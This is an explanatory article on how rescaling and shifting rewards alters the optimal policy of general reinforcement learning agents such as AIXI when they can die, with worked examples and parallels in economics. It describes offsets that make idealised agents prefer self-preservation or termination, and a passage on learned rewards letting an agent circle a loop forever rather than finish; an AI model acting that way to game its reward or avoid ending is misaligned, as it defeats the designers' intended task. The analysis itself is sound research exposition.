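# How Rescaling and Shifting Rewards Changes the Behaviour of General Reinforcement Learning Agents

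## What are a reward signal, a general reinforcement learning agent and a positive affine transformation?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents which learn by trial and error. An agent, usually a computer program, receives a number after each action it takes. These numbers are its reward signal, and designers build the agent to make their sum as large as possible, usually with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones. The designers must also choose a scale for the rewards, such as 0 to 1, 0 to 100 or −1 to 0.

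A positive affine transformation replaces every reward r with kr + c, where the scale k is greater than 0 and the offset c is any constant. The behaviour that was best before the change is usually still best after it, just as the warmer of two days is still the warmer one when Celsius is converted to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32. This rule can fail when the agent's actions affect how long it keeps receiving rewards. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that, for one kind of idealised agent, a shift of the reward range turns self-preserving behaviour (avoiding the end of the interaction) into suicidal behaviour (bringing that end about). The terms "self-preserving" and "suicidal" describe only what the agent does, not any feelings.

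### Actions, percepts and histories

The mathematical model behind this result divides time into steps. At step t, the agent takes an action aₜ, and the environment, which is everything outside the agent, returns a percept eₜ consisting of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot. Its actions are the movements of its motors and the data packets it sends over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward could come from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

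The history is the full list of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that maps the history to the next action. Because the policy determines what the agent does in every possible situation, researchers often use "agent" and "policy" interchangeably. An environment takes the history and the latest action and assigns a probability to each possible next percept. The percept at step t may depend on any of the agent's actions up to that point, but not on later ones.

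### Discounting and value

An agent that runs forever could collect an infinite sum of rewards, and there would be no sensible way to compare two such sums. Discounting avoids the problem. Each step t has a weight γₜ, which is never negative, and the weights of all steps together must have a finite sum. The total weight from step t onwards is

Γₜ = γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂ + …

The most common choice is geometric discounting, where γₜ = γᵗ for a fixed number γ between 0 and 1. Setting γₜ to 0 for every step after some last step gives the agent a finite lifetime.

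The value of a policy is the expected sum of its discounted future rewards, divided by Γₜ. The division turns the sum into a weighted average, so rewards between 0 and 1 give a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose γ = 1/2. The weights are then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which sum to 1. Policy A earns a reward of 1 at the first step and 0 at every later step, so its value is 1/2 × 1 = 0.5. Policy B earns 0 at the first step and 0.8 at every later step. The later steps have a total weight of 1/2, so B's value is 1/2 × 0.8 = 0.4, and A is better.

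With γ = 0.9 the order reverses. The first step now has only a tenth of the total weight, and the values are 0.1 for A and 0.72 for B. The two values of γ give different horizons, where the horizon is how far ahead rewards still count noticeably. Leike measures it as the number of steps after which at most a chosen small fraction of the weight remains. For a fraction of 1%, the horizon is 7 steps with γ = 1/2 and 44 steps with γ = 0.9.

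### Changing the scale and the offset

Much of the theory assumes rewards in the range [0,1]. The transformation with k = 1 and c = −1 subtracts 1 from every reward, which moves the range to [−1,0].

In the example of policies A and B with γ = 1/2, A earns 0 at the first step after the shift and −1 at every later step, so its value is −0.5. B earns −1 at the first step and −0.2 at every later step, so its value is −0.5 − 0.1 = −0.6. Both values have dropped by 1, and A still leads by 0.1. Doubling the original rewards (k = 2, c = 0) would give values of 1.0 and 0.8, which widens the lead but keeps the order. The definition requires k to be greater than 0 because a negative k would reverse the order and k = 0 would make all policies equally good.

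Martin and colleagues call the same operation a "positive linear transformation". The usual rule is that rescaling and shifting rewards leave the optimal policies unchanged. Leike states this rule with the condition that the environment is a probability measure, meaning that the probabilities of the possible next percepts always sum to 1. The example meets this condition because a reward is certain to arrive at every step under either policy, but many environments in the theory of general agents do not.

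### What makes the setting general

Most work on reinforcement learning assumes that the environment is a Markov decision process. In such an environment, the agent can see which state it is in, and the next percept depends only on that state and the agent's action. Most Atari 2600 games fit this description if each observation combines the last four frames.

General reinforcement learning makes weaker assumptions. The agent may not see everything that matters. Leike's example is a supermarket shopper who cannot see which items are missing at home and has to remember them. The theory also does not assume a finite set of states, or even states that the agent could recognise, and the next percept may depend on the whole history.

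The environment also does not need to allow recovery from mistakes. A program that loses an Atari game can play it again, so no error is final, but a robot that drives off a cliff may suffer fatal damage and be unable to learn from it. This relaxation matters most for the effect of an offset, because it lets the model include death, which is the end of the interaction, after which the agent receives no percepts and takes no actions.

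### AIμ and AIXI

The theory concerns ideal agents with unlimited computing power. One of them, AIμ (μ is the Greek letter mu), knows its true environment μ from the start and follows the policy with the highest value there. Because it has nothing to learn, it is easier to analyse than an agent that does.

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, does not know its environment. It works with a very large class of candidate environments, which includes every environment that a computer program could simulate, and it averages their predictions. The average is the mixture ξ (xi). Write h for the history, a for the latest action and e for a possible next percept. Then

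ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν, h) · ν(e | h, a)

where the sum runs over all environments ν in the class and w(ν, h) is the weight of environment ν after history h.

Simpler environments start with larger weights. Environment ν starts with weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is its Kolmogorov complexity. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) defines this as the length in bits of the shortest program that prints ν's position in a list of all the environments. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits starts with a weight of 1/1,024, and one with 20 bits starts with less than a millionth.

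After each percept, AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule. If two environments had equal weight, and one gave the percept a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2, the first now has four times the weight of the second. The update is simpler for candidates that make definite predictions. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as eliminating each program once it becomes inconsistent with the history. After the update, AIXI takes the action with the highest value under ξ.

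No computer can run AIXI exactly, and researchers disagree about whether it is the right ideal even in theory. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that AIXI is considered a theoretical gold standard because its class of candidate environments is arguably the most general possible. Leike rejects that status because AIXI's starting weights depend on the choice of a reference computer, and he shows that unlucky choices make the agent misbehave drastically. A theorem about AIXI is therefore best read as a statement about a family of idealised agents, and applying it to a working system requires further argument.

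AIXI is also separate from its environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) mentions the common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not part of the game. Nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy. Such an agent can die only if its percepts stop.

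### Probabilities that sum to less than 1

Suppose that after some action an environment assigns a probability of 0.6 to a percept with reward 1 and a probability of 0.3 to a percept with reward 0, and that no other percept is possible. The probabilities sum to 0.9. A probability measure would not permit this, but a semimeasure does. The formal requirement on a semimeasure is that the probability of a sequence must be at least as large as the summed probabilities of all its one-step continuations. For a probability measure the two must be equal. The shortfall at a given step is the semimeasure loss:

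loss = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a)

where the sum runs over all possible next percepts e. In the example the loss is 0.1. Martin and colleagues interpret it as the probability that the agent dies at that step, although Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is as natural to treat the loss as total ignorance.

Such gaps arise because some programs stop producing output. For example, a machine might read two coin flips and print 1 if the first is heads, print 0 if the flips are tails and then heads, and loop forever without printing anything if both are tails. It prints 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 with probability 1/4, and the remaining 1/4 is assigned to no symbol. AIXI's class includes environments with such gaps because it covers everything that machines of this general type can generate.

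No algorithm can filter out exactly the programs that stop printing symbols. A program that has run for a million steps without printing anything may print a symbol at the next step or never print one, and no general procedure can decide which. This is the halting problem. An algorithm can, however, run all the programs side by side and add up the weights of those that have already printed a given percept. This total rises towards the true probability, but there is no general way to tell how far it still has to go. Functions that an algorithm can approximate from below in this way are called "lower semicomputable", and AIXI's class consists of all the lower semicomputable semimeasures of the action-and-percept kind.

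*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a result for the simpler problem of predicting a sequence without taking actions. If a mixture leaves out every program that fails to produce infinite output, then for at least some reference computers, no algorithm can generate a series of guesses that converges to the mixture's probabilities.

An easier repair is to divide each probability by the sum, so that 0.6 and 0.3 in the example become 2/3 and 1/3. This procedure, called Solomonoff normalisation, gives a probability measure, but for the universal mixture the result is no longer lower semicomputable, meaning that no algorithm can approximate it from below. Martin and colleagues note that the halting problem rules out a lower semicomputable measure that is universal for all computable measures. AIXI therefore needs semimeasures only if its mixture must be both that broad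 and lower semicomputable.

The loss of the mixture ξ is the average of its components' losses, weighted by their current weights. If an environment with a loss of 0.1 holds half of the current weight and the other environments have no loss, the loss of ξ is 0.05.

### The recursive value function

With semimeasures in play, the definition of value needs some care. The recursive value function gives the value of taking action a after history h, and of following policy π from then on:

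V(h, a) = (1/Γₜ) · Σ ν(e | h, a) · [γₜ · r + Γₜ₊₁ · V(h, a, e)]

The sum runs over the possible percepts e, and r is the reward that e contains. The bracket adds the immediate reward, weighted by γₜ, to the value of everything that follows, V(h, a, e), weighted by Γₜ₊₁, the total weight of all the later steps. The formula multiplies each bracket by the probability of its percept and divides the sum by Γₜ.

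Leike and Hutter define Γₜ as the sum of the discount weights from step t to infinity. Martin and colleagues print it as the sum from step 1 to step t, which looks like a slip. The recursion yields a weighted average only if Γₜ = γₜ + Γₜ₊₁, which holds for the sum to infinity but not for the sum from step 1 to step t.

An older definition, the iterative value function, counts only the rewards in histories that continue forever. Leike and Hutter constructed an environment in which this leads an agent to choose the worse of two actions. The first action yields a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, while the second yields a tiny reward, after which the environment continues forever with no further reward. An agent that maximises expected reward should take the first action. The iterative definition gives that action a value of 0, because no history that begins with it continues forever,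 so the agent takes the second. The recursive definition counts every reward the agent receives. The two definitions agree when the environment is a probability measure.

The environment with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3 illustrates how the recursive function treats missing probability. Let γ = 1/2 and t = 1, so that γ₁ = 1/2, Γ₁ = 1 and Γ₂ = 1/2, and suppose the value from step 2 onwards is 0.8 after either percept. The percept with reward 1 contributes 0.6 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.54, and the percept with reward 0 contributes 0.3 × (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.12, so the value of the action is 0.66. The missing probability of 0.1 adds nothing, as if there were a 10% chance that the agent would receive a reward of 0 at every step from then on. It would also add nothing if the rewards ranged from −1 to 0.

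## When does shifting the rewards change which behaviour is best?

Shifting the rewards can change which policy is best when some policies keep the agent alive longer than others. The shift adds the same amount at every step the agent is alive, so it adds more in total to a longer life. If every policy leads to the same lifetime, the shift adds the same total to each and their ranking doesn't change.

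From here on, V is the expected sum of discounted rewards from the first step onwards, and Γ is the total weight of all steps. Leaving out the division by Γ shortens the formulas and does not affect which policy has the highest value.

### When the interaction never ends

Suppose that a reward arrives at every step forever, whatever the agent does. Replacing each reward r with kr + c turns the discounted sum of rewards into

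γ₁(kr₁ + c) + γ₂(kr₂ + c) + … = k(γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + …) + c(γ₁ + γ₂ + …)

The first bracket on the right is the old sum of rewards, and the second is Γ. Taking the expected value of both sides gives

new value = kV + cΓ

Γ depends only on the discount weights, so it is the same for every policy. The difference between the new values of policies A and B is therefore k times the old difference. Because k is positive, the better policy stays better. In the earlier example with γ = 1/2, Γ was 1, and subtracting 1 from every reward lowered both values by 1.

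Sutton and Barto (2018) set this derivation as an exercise in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook of the field. An agent in a grid earns positive rewards for reaching goals, negative rewards for running into the edge and zero otherwise, and they ask whether the signs of these rewards matter or only the intervals between them. In their notation the next reward has weight 1, the one after it γ, then γ² and so on, so the weights sum to 1/(1 − γ). Adding c to every reward therefore adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every state. With γ = 0.9, for example, adding 1 to every reward raises every value by 10. Only the intervals matter, because every value changes by the same amount. In *RL theory II*, a course exercise, Haeusler (2013) asks for the new values when a designer both scales and shifts the rewards. If the designer multiplies every reward by k and then adds c, a state's value changes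 from V to kV + c/(1 − γ).

### When the agent's actions affect when it ends

Now suppose that the agent can die. An offset of c adds γₜc to the sum at step t if the agent is still alive to receive a reward, and nothing if it is dead. Write pₜ for the probability that the agent receives a percept at step t. The expected discounted lifetime is

L = γ₁p₁ + γ₂p₂ + γ₃p₃ + …

and the same derivation as before now gives

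new value = kV + cL

The only change is that L replaces Γ, but L can differ between policies. If the agent never dies, every pₜ is 1 and L equals Γ.

The environment with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3 provides a check, since the agent there had a 10% chance of dying at the first step and its action had a value of 0.66. If the agent cannot die later, its expected discounted lifetime is 0.9, so subtracting 1 from every reward should lower the value by 0.9 to −0.24. The recursive value function gives the same result, because the two percepts now contribute 0.6 × (0 − 0.1) = −0.06 and 0.3 × (−0.5 − 0.1) = −0.18. Without the risk of death, the same shift would have lowered the value by 1.

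To find the offset at which policies A and B tie, set their new values equal, so that kV(A) + cL(A) = kV(B) + cL(B). Solving for c gives

c* = k · (V(A) − V(B)) / (L(B) − L(A))

The offset c* exists whenever the two policies have different lifetimes. The policy with the longer lifetime has the higher value when the offset is above c*, and the policy with the shorter lifetime does when it is below. If the lifetimes are equal, no offset can change how the two policies rank.

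A similar rule holds when the agent has many policies to choose from. Suppose A is best at offset c, and B is best at a higher offset c′. Then

kV(A) + cL(A) ≥ kV(B) + cL(B)

kV(B) + c′L(B) ≥ kV(A) + c′L(A)

If we add the two inequalities and cancel the common terms, we get (c′ − c)(L(B) − L(A)) ≥ 0. Since c′ is larger than c, L(B) must be at least as large as L(A). Raising the offset therefore never shortens the lifetime of the best policy.

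Scaling alone does not change which behaviour is best, because with c = 0 the new value is kV, and multiplying every value by the same positive number preserves their order. Scale does affect how large an offset must be to change the best behaviour, since that threshold, c*, is proportional to k. The horizon also matters, because a long horizon can widen the gap between the lifetimes of two policies.

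### The perilous environment

Wyeth and Hutter describe a small environment, "perilous", in which these quantities are easy to calculate. At every step the agent chooses action 1 or action 2, and its reward equals the number of the action. Action 1 is safe, but action 2 ends the interaction with probability 1/2, in which case the agent does not receive the reward for that step. The discount weights are again 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

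An agent that always takes action 1 receives a reward of 1 at every step, so its value is 1. An agent that always takes action 2 reaches step t, and receives its reward there, with probability 1/2ᵗ. The weight of that step is also 1/2ᵗ, so the value is

2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2 × 1/3 = 2/3

The safe policy is better. No mixture of the two actions can beat it, because the agent faces the same choice at every step for as long as it lives.

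Wyeth and Hutter stop at these two values. They do not calculate what an offset would do, but the formula for c* supplies the answer. The safe policy has an expected discounted lifetime of 1. The risky policy has a lifetime of 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. With k = 1, the two policies tie at

c* = (1 − 2/3) / (1/3 − 1) = −1/2

The values at several offsets are as follows.

| Offset | Reward for action 1 | Reward for action 2 | Value of always taking action 1 | Value of always taking action 2 |
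|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| −0.25 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| −3 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −0.33 |

At an offset of −0.75, both rewards are still positive, yet the best policy has a 50% chance of death at every step. So the sign of the rewards does not determine which policy is best. If the safe action gives a reward of r₁ and the risky action gives r₂, the two policies have values of r₁ and r₂/3, so the risky policy is better when r₂ is more than three times r₁. The original rewards are 1 and 2, so the safe policy is better. Subtracting 0.5 from both gives 0.5 and 1.5, and the two policies tie. Subtracting any more makes the risky policy better. The difference between the rewards is always 1, but each subtraction reduces how much reward the agent loses by dying.

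Multiplying both rewards by the same number does not change their ratio, so it cannot change which policy is best. It does change c*, the offset at which the policies tie. With rewards of 100 and 200, c* is −50, so subtracting 1 from both rewards does not change the choice. With rewards of 1 and 2, subtracting 1 makes the risky policy best.

The result also depends on whether death comes before or after the reward. If the agent received its reward of 2 before facing the 50% chance of death, the risky policy would have a value of 4/3 and a lifetime of 2/3. It would be the better policy before any shift, and the designer would have to add more than 1 to every reward to make the safe policy better.

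Multiplying the rewards by k leaves the best policy unchanged only because time after death counts as 0, which stays 0 when multiplied by k. If the designer sets a death reward of 1 per step, the best policy can depend on scale. The time the risky policy spends dead has an expected weight of 2/3, so its value rises from 2/3 to 4/3, above the safe policy's value of 1. If the designer then triples the rewards for the two actions but leaves the death reward at 1, the safe policy has a value of 3 and the risky one a value of 2 + 2/3. The safe policy is then best again, although the offset is still 0.

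### Mazes, poles and other tasks that end

Many practical tasks come in episodes, which are separate runs from start to end, such as plays of a game. Just after the exercise on the never-ending grid, Sutton and Barto ask whether adding a constant to all the rewards would also leave an episodic task unchanged, giving maze running as an example. They do not print an answer, but one follows from the lifetime formula.

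Elsewhere in the book, they note that designers often give a maze-running robot a reward of −1 for every step before it escapes, which encourages it to escape quickly. Suppose one route out takes 10 steps and another takes 20, and there is no discounting, so the lifetime is the number of steps. The totals are −10 and −20, and the short route is better. Adding 1 to every reward makes both totals 0. Adding 2 instead makes them 10 and 20, so the long route is better, and a robot that could wander indefinitely would do better still by never leaving. The answer to the exercise is therefore that adding a constant can change the task.

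An offset can also improve a badly designed reward. In another exercise, again without discounting, the robot receives 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, and it shows no improvement during training. The 10-step and 20-step routes both total 1, so the robot gains nothing by escaping sooner. Subtracting 0.1 from every reward changes the totals to 0 and −1 respectively, which makes the 10-step route strictly better.

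Sutton and Barto formulate the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart in two ways. In the episodic version, the agent receives 1 for every step on which the pole stays up, and the episode ends when it falls. In the continuing version, the agent receives −1 for each failure and 0 otherwise, future rewards are discounted, and the task carries on after the pole is reset. In both versions, the best policy keeps the pole up for as long as possible. Subtracting 2 from every reward changes the best policy only in the episodic version. Each further step of balancing then gives the agent −1, so the best policy drops the pole at once. In the continuing version, the subtraction lowers the reward by 2 on every step whether or not the pole falls, so the best policy still keeps it up.

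*Machine Learning Worksheet 6*, by Schmidhuber, Graves and colleagues, asks students to prove that adding a constant c to every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged in an undiscounted episodic task of length τ. From step t, τ − t rewards remain under every policy, so the constant adds c(τ − t) to every value. This is consistent with the maze example because the proof requires τ to be fixed. If the episode ended as soon as the agent reached its goal, τ would depend on the policy and the proof would fail.

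Researchers sometimes state the rule without this condition. Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2023), in *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning*, normalise the rewards they use to train simulated robots, citing a lemma that the best policy is "invariant to affine transformations in the reward function". Their proof adds the constant over infinitely many steps to get c/(1 − γ). This is sound for tasks that never end, but they state the lemma without that restriction. The omission need not have affected their results. In their door-opening task, for example, the stored runs all have 500 steps, and adding a constant does not change which policy is best when every run has the same length. Their grid-world task is less clear, because the agent is meant to take as few steps as possible. If runs there end at the goal, the proof does not cover them.

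The condition also matters when a program learns the rewards from people instead of receiving them from a designer. In a common method, people compare two short segments of behaviour, and the program looks for rewards that explain their choices. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual assumption that the probability of choosing a segment depends on the difference between the two segments' total rewards. Because the segments have equal lengths, adding the same number to every reward doesn't change this difference. For example, if two three-step segments have totals of 5 and 4, adding 10 to every reward makes the totals 35 and 34. The comparisons therefore fit any offset equally well, and the learned rewards may contain an arbitrary one. Knox and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, even unlimited comparisons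 may fail to identify rewards with the same best policies as the true rewards when runs of different lengths are possible from the same state.

Small errors in learned rewards can have a similar effect. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) study programs that in effect learn how much worse each action is than the best available one. The best action in every state should score 0 and all others less. If the scores were exact, an agent that treated them as rewards could collect at most 0 from any state, which is also what it collects after the episode ends. But the learned scores are approximate, and Knox and colleagues find that the harm from errors depends on the task's loops, which are paths that return to their starting state. If errors raise the total around a loop above 0, an agent without discounting can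 gain more by circling forever than by finishing.

### Does this contradict utility theory?

Adding a constant to every reward can change which choice is best, although a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s appears to rule this out. They showed that if a person's choices between gambles meet certain consistency conditions, the person chooses as if to maximise the expected value of a number attached to each outcome, called its utility. The choices determine these utilities only up to a positive affine transformation, so multiplying every utility by a positive k and adding c describes the same preferences.

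The two results are compatible because von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities belong to outcomes, and an outcome here is a whole history, not a single reward. A history's utility is the discounted sum of its rewards. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, adding c to every reward adds c to the utility of a history that never ends, c/2 to the utility of one that ends after one reward, and nothing to the utility of one that ends before any reward arrives. A shift of the kind von Neumann and Morgenstern considered would add the same amount to all three.

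In the perilous environment, adding c to the utility of every history, however short, gives the safe policy a value of 1 + c and the risky one a value of 2/3 + c, so the safe policy is better for any c. This calculation requires the probabilities of all histories, including those that stop, to sum to 1. Wyeth and Hutter show that this is possible by proving that every semimeasure of the relevant kind corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability measure over finite and infinite histories. The probability missing from the next percept becomes the probability that the history stops there. They note that assigning utilities on this larger space brings the agent back within von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory.

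The usual shift of rewards therefore applies to life and not to death. A small rearrangement of the lifetime formula makes this explicit. With k = 1,

V + cL = [V − c(Γ − L)] + cΓ

Γ − L is the expected discount weight of the time the agent spends dead. The last term, cΓ, is the same for every policy, so we can ignore it. The remaining terms give the value of an agent whose rewards in life are unchanged but whose death reward is −c. So subtracting 0.5 from every reward in the perilous environment is equivalent to leaving the agent's rewards in life alone and giving it a reward of 0.5 for every step after its death.

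Sutton and Barto's account of how episodes end leads to the same conclusion. They treat the end of an episode as entry into an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where every reward is zero. If the designer adds c to those zeros as well, rewards never stop, and the new value is kV + cΓ for every policy. Shifting the death reward along with all the others is therefore one way to prevent an unintended reversal.

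### The value of life in economics

Economists ran into the same issue when they began to estimate how much people would pay for a longer or safer life. Adding a constant to a person's utility has no consequences in most of economics, but *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy* (Rosen, 1988) explains why it needs more care when the person may die.

Rosen begins with a person who survives with probability p and then enjoys utility a(x) from consumption x. If the person dies, utility is a constant M. Expected utility is

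p · a(x) + (1 − p) · M

Subtracting M from the utility of both life and death leaves p · (a(x) − M), which ranks gambles in the same order. Rosen allows any such transformation, as long as the same one applies to both life and death. Only the difference between the two utilities matters, and adding a constant to the utility of life alone changes it.

The effect on behaviour can be large. Rosen defines the value of life as the amount a person would pay for a small increase in the probability of survival. He assumes that survivors share the wealth of those who die, so a higher chance of survival also means a smaller share for each survivor. Write u(x) for a(x) − M, and u′(x) for the extra utility from one more unit of consumption. For a person without earnings, his formula then becomes

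value of life = u(x)/u′(x) − x

Suppose a(x) = √x and consumption is 9. If M is 0, the value of life is 18 − 9 = 9. If M is 1, it is 12 − 9 = 3, so the person would pay only a third as much for the same gain in safety. If M is 1 and consumption is 2.25, the value is −0.75. Life is still better than death for this person, since √2.25 is 1.5, which is greater than M. But the formula implies they would pay to lower their chance of survival, because survivors would then have more to consume. Rosen adds that such a person would already be taking extra risks to reach a higher level of consumption, after which the value of life is zero rather than negative.

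He also considers a person with a known lifespan and a steady flow of utility, where later utility counts for less. Assigning M to every moment after death is the same as subtracting M from every moment of life and adding a total that does not depend on how long the person lives. This is the same rearrangement as in the previous section of the argument, with M in place of the death reward.

In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), Hall and Jones add a constant to each year's utility to explain why Americans spend a growing share of their resources on health. That share rose from 5.2% in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000. In their basic model, lifetime utility is life expectancy multiplied by utility per year, and utility after death is set to zero. Adding the constant therefore makes longevity more valuable relative to consumption, a point they credit to Rosen.

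In one case of Hall and Jones's model, yearly utility is b − 1/x, where b is the constant and x is consumption. Dividing this by the extra utility from one more unit of consumption, 1/x², gives the value of an additional year of life as bx² − x. With a consumption of 10 and b = 0.2, a year is worth 10 units of consumption. Raising b to 0.3 doubles that to 20, although the person would still make the same choices between goods within a year. If b stays at 0.2 and consumption doubles to 20, the value of a year rises from 10 to 60. As people grow richer, further consumption adds less to their utility, while another year of life does not lose its value in the same way. Hall and Jones therefore project that the best share of spending for health is likely to exceed 30% by the middle of the century. That figure depends on their estimates of how well health spending extends life, but the constant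 would affect the value of a year whatever those estimates were.

A model of economic growth by Jones contains a choice that is even closer to the perilous environment. A person decides whether to carry out research that will probably raise consumption but has a small chance of causing a fatal disaster. Utility again includes a constant, and death again counts as zero. Suppose that utility is b − 1/x, consumption is 1, and research has a 1% chance of killing the person and otherwise raises consumption by 10%. The expected utility is then about 0.99b − 0.9 with research and b − 1 without it. The two are equal when b is 10, and research is the better choice only when b is lower. The formula for c* gives the same answer, (−0.9 + 1)/(1 − 0.99) = 10, when the probabilities of survival replace the two lifetimes.

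## Why does a small offset matter more when the horizon is long?

An offset is added to the reward at every step the agent stays alive. With a longer horizon, more of the later steps carry weight, so a smaller offset can outweigh the same one-off reward.

### Leaving now or staying for ever

Suppose an agent must choose once between leaving and staying. If it leaves, it receives a reward of R at this step and the interaction ends. If it stays, the interaction never ends and every reward from this step on is 0. For any positive R, leaving is better.

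Now add c to every reward the agent receives. Leaving gives R + c. With geometric discounting, and a weight of 1 on the present step, staying gives

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

Staying is better when this sum exceeds R + c, which happens when

c > R(1 − γ)/γ

With R = 10, the thresholds are as follows.

| γ | Total weight of all later steps | Offset above which staying is better |
|---|---|---|
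| 0.9 | 9 | 1.11 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.101 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 0.0100 |

The threshold is R divided by the total weight of the later steps. This agrees with the formula for c*, because the discounted lifetime is 1 for leaving and 1/(1 − γ) for staying.

With γ = 0.999, adding 0.011 to every reward is enough to make the agent stay, so it gives up 10 in original reward and gets none in return. The lifetime formula also bounds this loss. If policy A was best before the offset c and B is best after it, then V(B) + cL(B) is at least V(A) + cL(A), so the loss V(A) − V(B) is at most c(L(B) − L(A)). In this example, the loss from an offset of 0.011 is at most about 11 with γ = 0.999 and about 0.1 with γ = 0.9.

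The same arithmetic applies to an agent that is penalised for leaving. If R is −10, the thresholds in the table become negative. With γ = 0.999, subtracting 0.011 from every reward makes the total −11 for staying and −10.011 for leaving. The best policy is then to accept a penalty of 10 to bring about the end.

### A fixed lifetime

Lattimore and Hutter (2011) mention in *Time Consistent Discounting* that geometric discounting can be justified by treating the agent as if it dies with probability 1 − γ at each step and does not care what happens afterwards. An agent with γ = 0.999 then expects 999 further steps, and the threshold is R divided by 999.

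A fixed lifetime gives nearly the same formula. For a lifetime of m steps, Leike and Hutter give every step up to m a weight of 1. At the first step, leaving gives R + c and staying gives mc, so staying is better when

c > R/(m − 1)

With R = 10, the threshold is 1 for a lifetime of 11 steps, 0.1 for 101 steps and 0.01 for 1,001 steps. It approaches zero as m grows.

If the offer comes later, at step t, only m − t further steps remain and the threshold is R/(m − t). With a lifetime of 101 steps, R = 10 and an offset of 0.2, the agent stays if the offer comes before step 51 and leaves if it comes after. A later offer makes leaving more attractive because the agent has fewer steps left in which to collect the offset.

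So far the agent has had only one chance to leave. If it can leave at any step, the threshold under geometric discounting stays the same, because waiting one step changes the total from R + c to c + γ(R + c), which is an improvement exactly when c > R(1 − γ)/γ. With a fixed lifetime and no discounting, the threshold falls to zero, so for any positive offset the agent does best to collect c at every step and leave at the last one.

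### When the horizon has no limit

Without discounting or a fixed lifetime, staying gives an infinite total reward whether the offset is 0.01 or 0.02, so we cannot tell from the totals that 0.02 is better.

Lattimore and Hutter discuss a proposal to drop discounting and build the weighting of later rewards into the environment. The proposal works if the expected sum of the remaining rewards tends to 0 as time passes. Rewards of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet this condition, since they sum to 1. But adding 0.01 to each reward makes the sum of the remaining rewards infinite at every step. Subtracting 0.01 eventually makes the rewards negative, which violates Lattimore and Hutter's assumption that rewards lie between 0 and 1. A designer who drops discounting in this way therefore cannot choose the zero point freely.

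An agent can instead maximise its average reward per step over an unlimited future. If it leaves, and every step after its death counts as 0, its average over m steps is (R + c)/m, which tends to 0 as m grows. If it stays, its average is c. Any positive offset therefore makes staying better, and any negative offset makes leaving better, however large R is. At an offset of 0 the two options tie, so the average-reward criterion does not preserve the original preference for leaving.

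R drops out because, as Hutter (2006) proves in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, no finite initial stretch of rewards affects the long-run average. Hutter also considers this a defect, writing that "immortal agents are lazy". In one of his examples, an agent receives a single reward of (k − 1)/k if it first takes a certain action at step k. With a lifetime of m steps, it should wait until step m. As m grows without limit, the best policy becomes waiting for ever, which earns nothing even though the agent could have earned a reward arbitrarily close to 1.

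The threshold tends to 0 in the leave-or-stay example only because staying originally paid 0. Suppose that it pays a at every step instead. Staying is then better when

c > (R(1 − γ) − a)/γ

As γ approaches 1, this threshold tends to −a. With R = 10 and a = 0.05, the threshold is 1.06 at γ = 0.9, 0.051 at γ = 0.99 and −0.040 at γ = 0.999. The agent with the longest horizon would stay without any offset, and a designer would have to subtract more than 0.04 from every reward to make it leave.

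A longer horizon can even require a larger offset to change which policy is better. In the perilous environment, where the risky action gives a reward 1 higher than the safe one but first carries a 50% chance of death, the two policies tied at an offset of −0.5 with γ = 1/2. For any γ, if the safe action gives a reward of r after the shift, always taking it has value r/(1 − γ), and always taking the risky action has value (r + 1)/(2 − γ). These are equal when r = 1 − γ. Since r was 1 before the shift, the policies tie at an offset of −γ, which is −0.9 for γ = 0.9 and −0.99 for γ = 0.99.

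In both examples, lengthening the horizon moves the threshold towards the offset at which the average reward for staying alive is 0 per step. A small offset matters greatly to a farsighted agent when its average reward while alive is close to 0. When that average is well above or below 0, a small offset may make no difference.

### Horizons that grow with age

Between geometric discounting and no discounting lie discount functions under which the agent becomes more farsighted as it ages. Hutter favours the quadratic one,

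γₜ = 1/(t(t + 1))

The weight at step t is 1/t − 1/(t + 1), so the weights from step t onwards sum to Γₜ = 1/t. Half of that sum remains after another t steps. An agent at step 10 therefore looks roughly 10 steps ahead, and an agent at step 1,000 looks roughly 1,000 steps ahead. Hutter compares this with people, who at the age of k years usually do not plan for much more than the next k years. He also points out that the designer does not have to choose a time scale in advance, whereas using m or γ requires one.

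If the offer to leave comes at step t, leaving has a discounted total of (R + c)/(t(t + 1)) and staying has one of c/t. Multiplying both by t(t + 1) gives R + c and c(t + 1), so staying is better when

c > R/t

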